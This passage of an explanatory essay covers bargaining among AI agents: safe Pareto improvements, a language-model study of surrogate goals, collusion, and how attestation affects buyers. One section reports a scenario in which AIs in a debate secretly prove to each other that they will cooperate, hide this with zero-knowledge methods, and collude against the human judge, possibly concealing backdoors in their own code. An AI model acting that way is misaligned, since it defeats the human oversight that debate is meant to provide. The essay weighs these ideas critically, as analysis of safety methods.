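DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each party should be willing to renegotiate at least far enough to get the lowest payoff it could receive in any efficient outcome. Their main assumption is that nobody expects to be punished for being willing to renegotiate. In the meeting example, this guarantees each person a payoff of 1. It would do little for A and B, because either of them would get 0 by conceding everything, the same as with no deal. The guarantee matters most when a failed bargain is much worse than giving in, as in a war. *CLR's Safe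 Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives the example of two sides that agree to honour the outcome of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

Making a clash less harmful may encourage both sides to demand more. Suppose A and B agree to make a smaller deal, worth 2 to each, if both bind themselves. If each still binds itself 75% of the time, each one's average gain rises from 8.75 to about 9.9. But binding is now less risky, so in the new equilibrium each does it 83% of the time, and the average gain falls to 7.5, leaving both worse off than without the agreement. DiGiovanni's agenda therefore includes the question of how an agent could show that its demands are no higher than they would have been without the agreement. The parties might also insist on different agreements of this kind, or bind themselves too early to adopt one.

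Surrogate goals apply the same idea to threats. Bob makes his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on negative advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money and is just as likely to get what she wants. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob's business is unharmed. (To give Alice a reason to switch, the agent could be slightly less willing to give in to the original threat.)

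Oesterheld and colleagues tested surrogate goals with language models in 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. The model was meant to respond to both threats in the same way, but simply telling it to do so worked poorly. Three separate prompts worked better: one detected a threat to burn money, the next translated it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and the last asked the model to respond to the translation. Fine-tuning worked about as well as the three prompts but had more side effects. In scenarios where money might burn for other reasons, such as a bush fire, the prompts changed the model's behaviour by 1 to 5%, compared with about 9% after fine-tuning.

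The models were old, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and nobody had to convince anyone in Alice's role that the surrogate goal was real. Remote attestation could help, since the code that runs the three prompts is short enough for Alice to read. She would still have to test how the model responds to the prompts.

### Collusion against outsiders

Two parties that can trust each other may use that trust against a third. In the sealed-bid auction described earlier, A's cost is 80, its rivals' costs are 95 and 110, and A wins the job at a price of 95. If A pays the lower-cost rival 5 to stay out, the price rises to 110. A gains 10, the rival gains 5, and the buyer loses 15. Without a binding agreement, the rival has to trust A to pay afterwards, and it can't take A to court over an illegal deal. An escrow program that pays the rival when A's signed contract shows a price of 110 would remove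 the need for that trust.

Agents might also collude against the people they act for. *Proof of Collusion*, an informal post, considers debate, a safety method in which AIs point out flaws in each other's reasoning for a human judge. The AIs have different goals, which are supposed to keep them from colluding. In the post's scenario, each AI analyses its own network and formally proves that it will keep a secret agreement. It compresses the proof so that the other can check it by reading a few random bits, and uses zero-knowledge methods to hide everything else about itself. The AIs could then pretend to debate while working together against the judge.

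The post's author says the arguments are not watertight. The arguments assume that an AI can prove how a large neural network, itself, will behave, which nobody can do today. Nisan Stiennon adds that an AI could prove that one program will cooperate and then let a different program act. The AIs would therefore need trustworthy hardware to show which program is in control. The AIs might also hide backdoors in their own code that no other AI could feasibly find.

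A commenter on the post expects such proofs to arrive only after people have either solved AI alignment or failed to survive, and adds that being able to prove how a network will behave would make AI safety much easier. This answer is reasonable for secret agreements between whole minds, but not for the auction, where A and its rival need only a short program and a signed contract.

The buyer could ask bidders to prove that they have no side agreements, but that is as hard as proving they have no other debts. A better defence is for an agent's owner to run the agent in an Airlock with no tool for making other contracts. This would block side payments, but not every form of tacit cooperation.

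### Buyers without proof

Attestations can also hurt honest parties who can't get them. Suppose 90 of A's 100 potential buyers are solvent. Without any proof, A can sell to all of them at 100 and still make a profit. As more of the solvent buyers obtain proof, the group without it becomes riskier, and A has to charge that group more to cover its cost of 80:

| Solvent buyers with proof | Share of the others that can pay | Lowest price at which A can serve the others |
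|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 89 |
| 60 | 75% | 107 |
| 70 | 67% | 120 |
| 80 | 50% | 160 |

The capacity is worth only 120 to a buyer. Once 80 solvent buyers have proof, the other ten can't buy at any price A could accept, although they are as able to pay as before.

The ability to make commitments can divide bargainers in a similar way. Schelling imagines a society in which only members of one cult can make promises that everyone knows are binding. The members have the advantage because outsiders can't bind themselves to a final offer. If A can bind itself to 115 and B can't bind itself to anything, B gets 5 instead of 20. People who haggle with AI agents could be in B's position.

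Whoever signs the attestations also gains power. At a price of 100, a solvent B would pay up to 20 for proof, so a custodian without competitors could take almost everything B gains from the deal. The custodian could also shut B out of the market by refusing to sign. Chip makers and large cloud providers have similar power over suppliers that need remote attestation. If buyers also want a reputable company to vouch for the building, a small hosting firm may struggle to compete even if its machines are just as secure.

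Open standards can solve part of this problem. If every custodian uses the same format, B can switch to a cheaper one and A can check the new signature with its existing software. But a standard can't make A trust the new custodian. Competition should lower fees, though it also lets insolvent buyers look for the most careless issuer. A will then accept only issuers it considers reliable, and honest new issuers may struggle to gain acceptance.

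Proofs that don't need an issuer's permission may help more. B can use a notarised web session if its bank refuses to sign anything, and a provider that can afford proofs of inference doesn't have to depend on a chip maker.

A buyer with 100 in cash can also put it in escrow, which avoids the question of whether it can pay. That doesn't help an honest buyer who planned to pay from what it would earn by using the capacity. Such a buyer could get credit when A sold to everyone, but may lose it once most other buyers can prove they already have the money.
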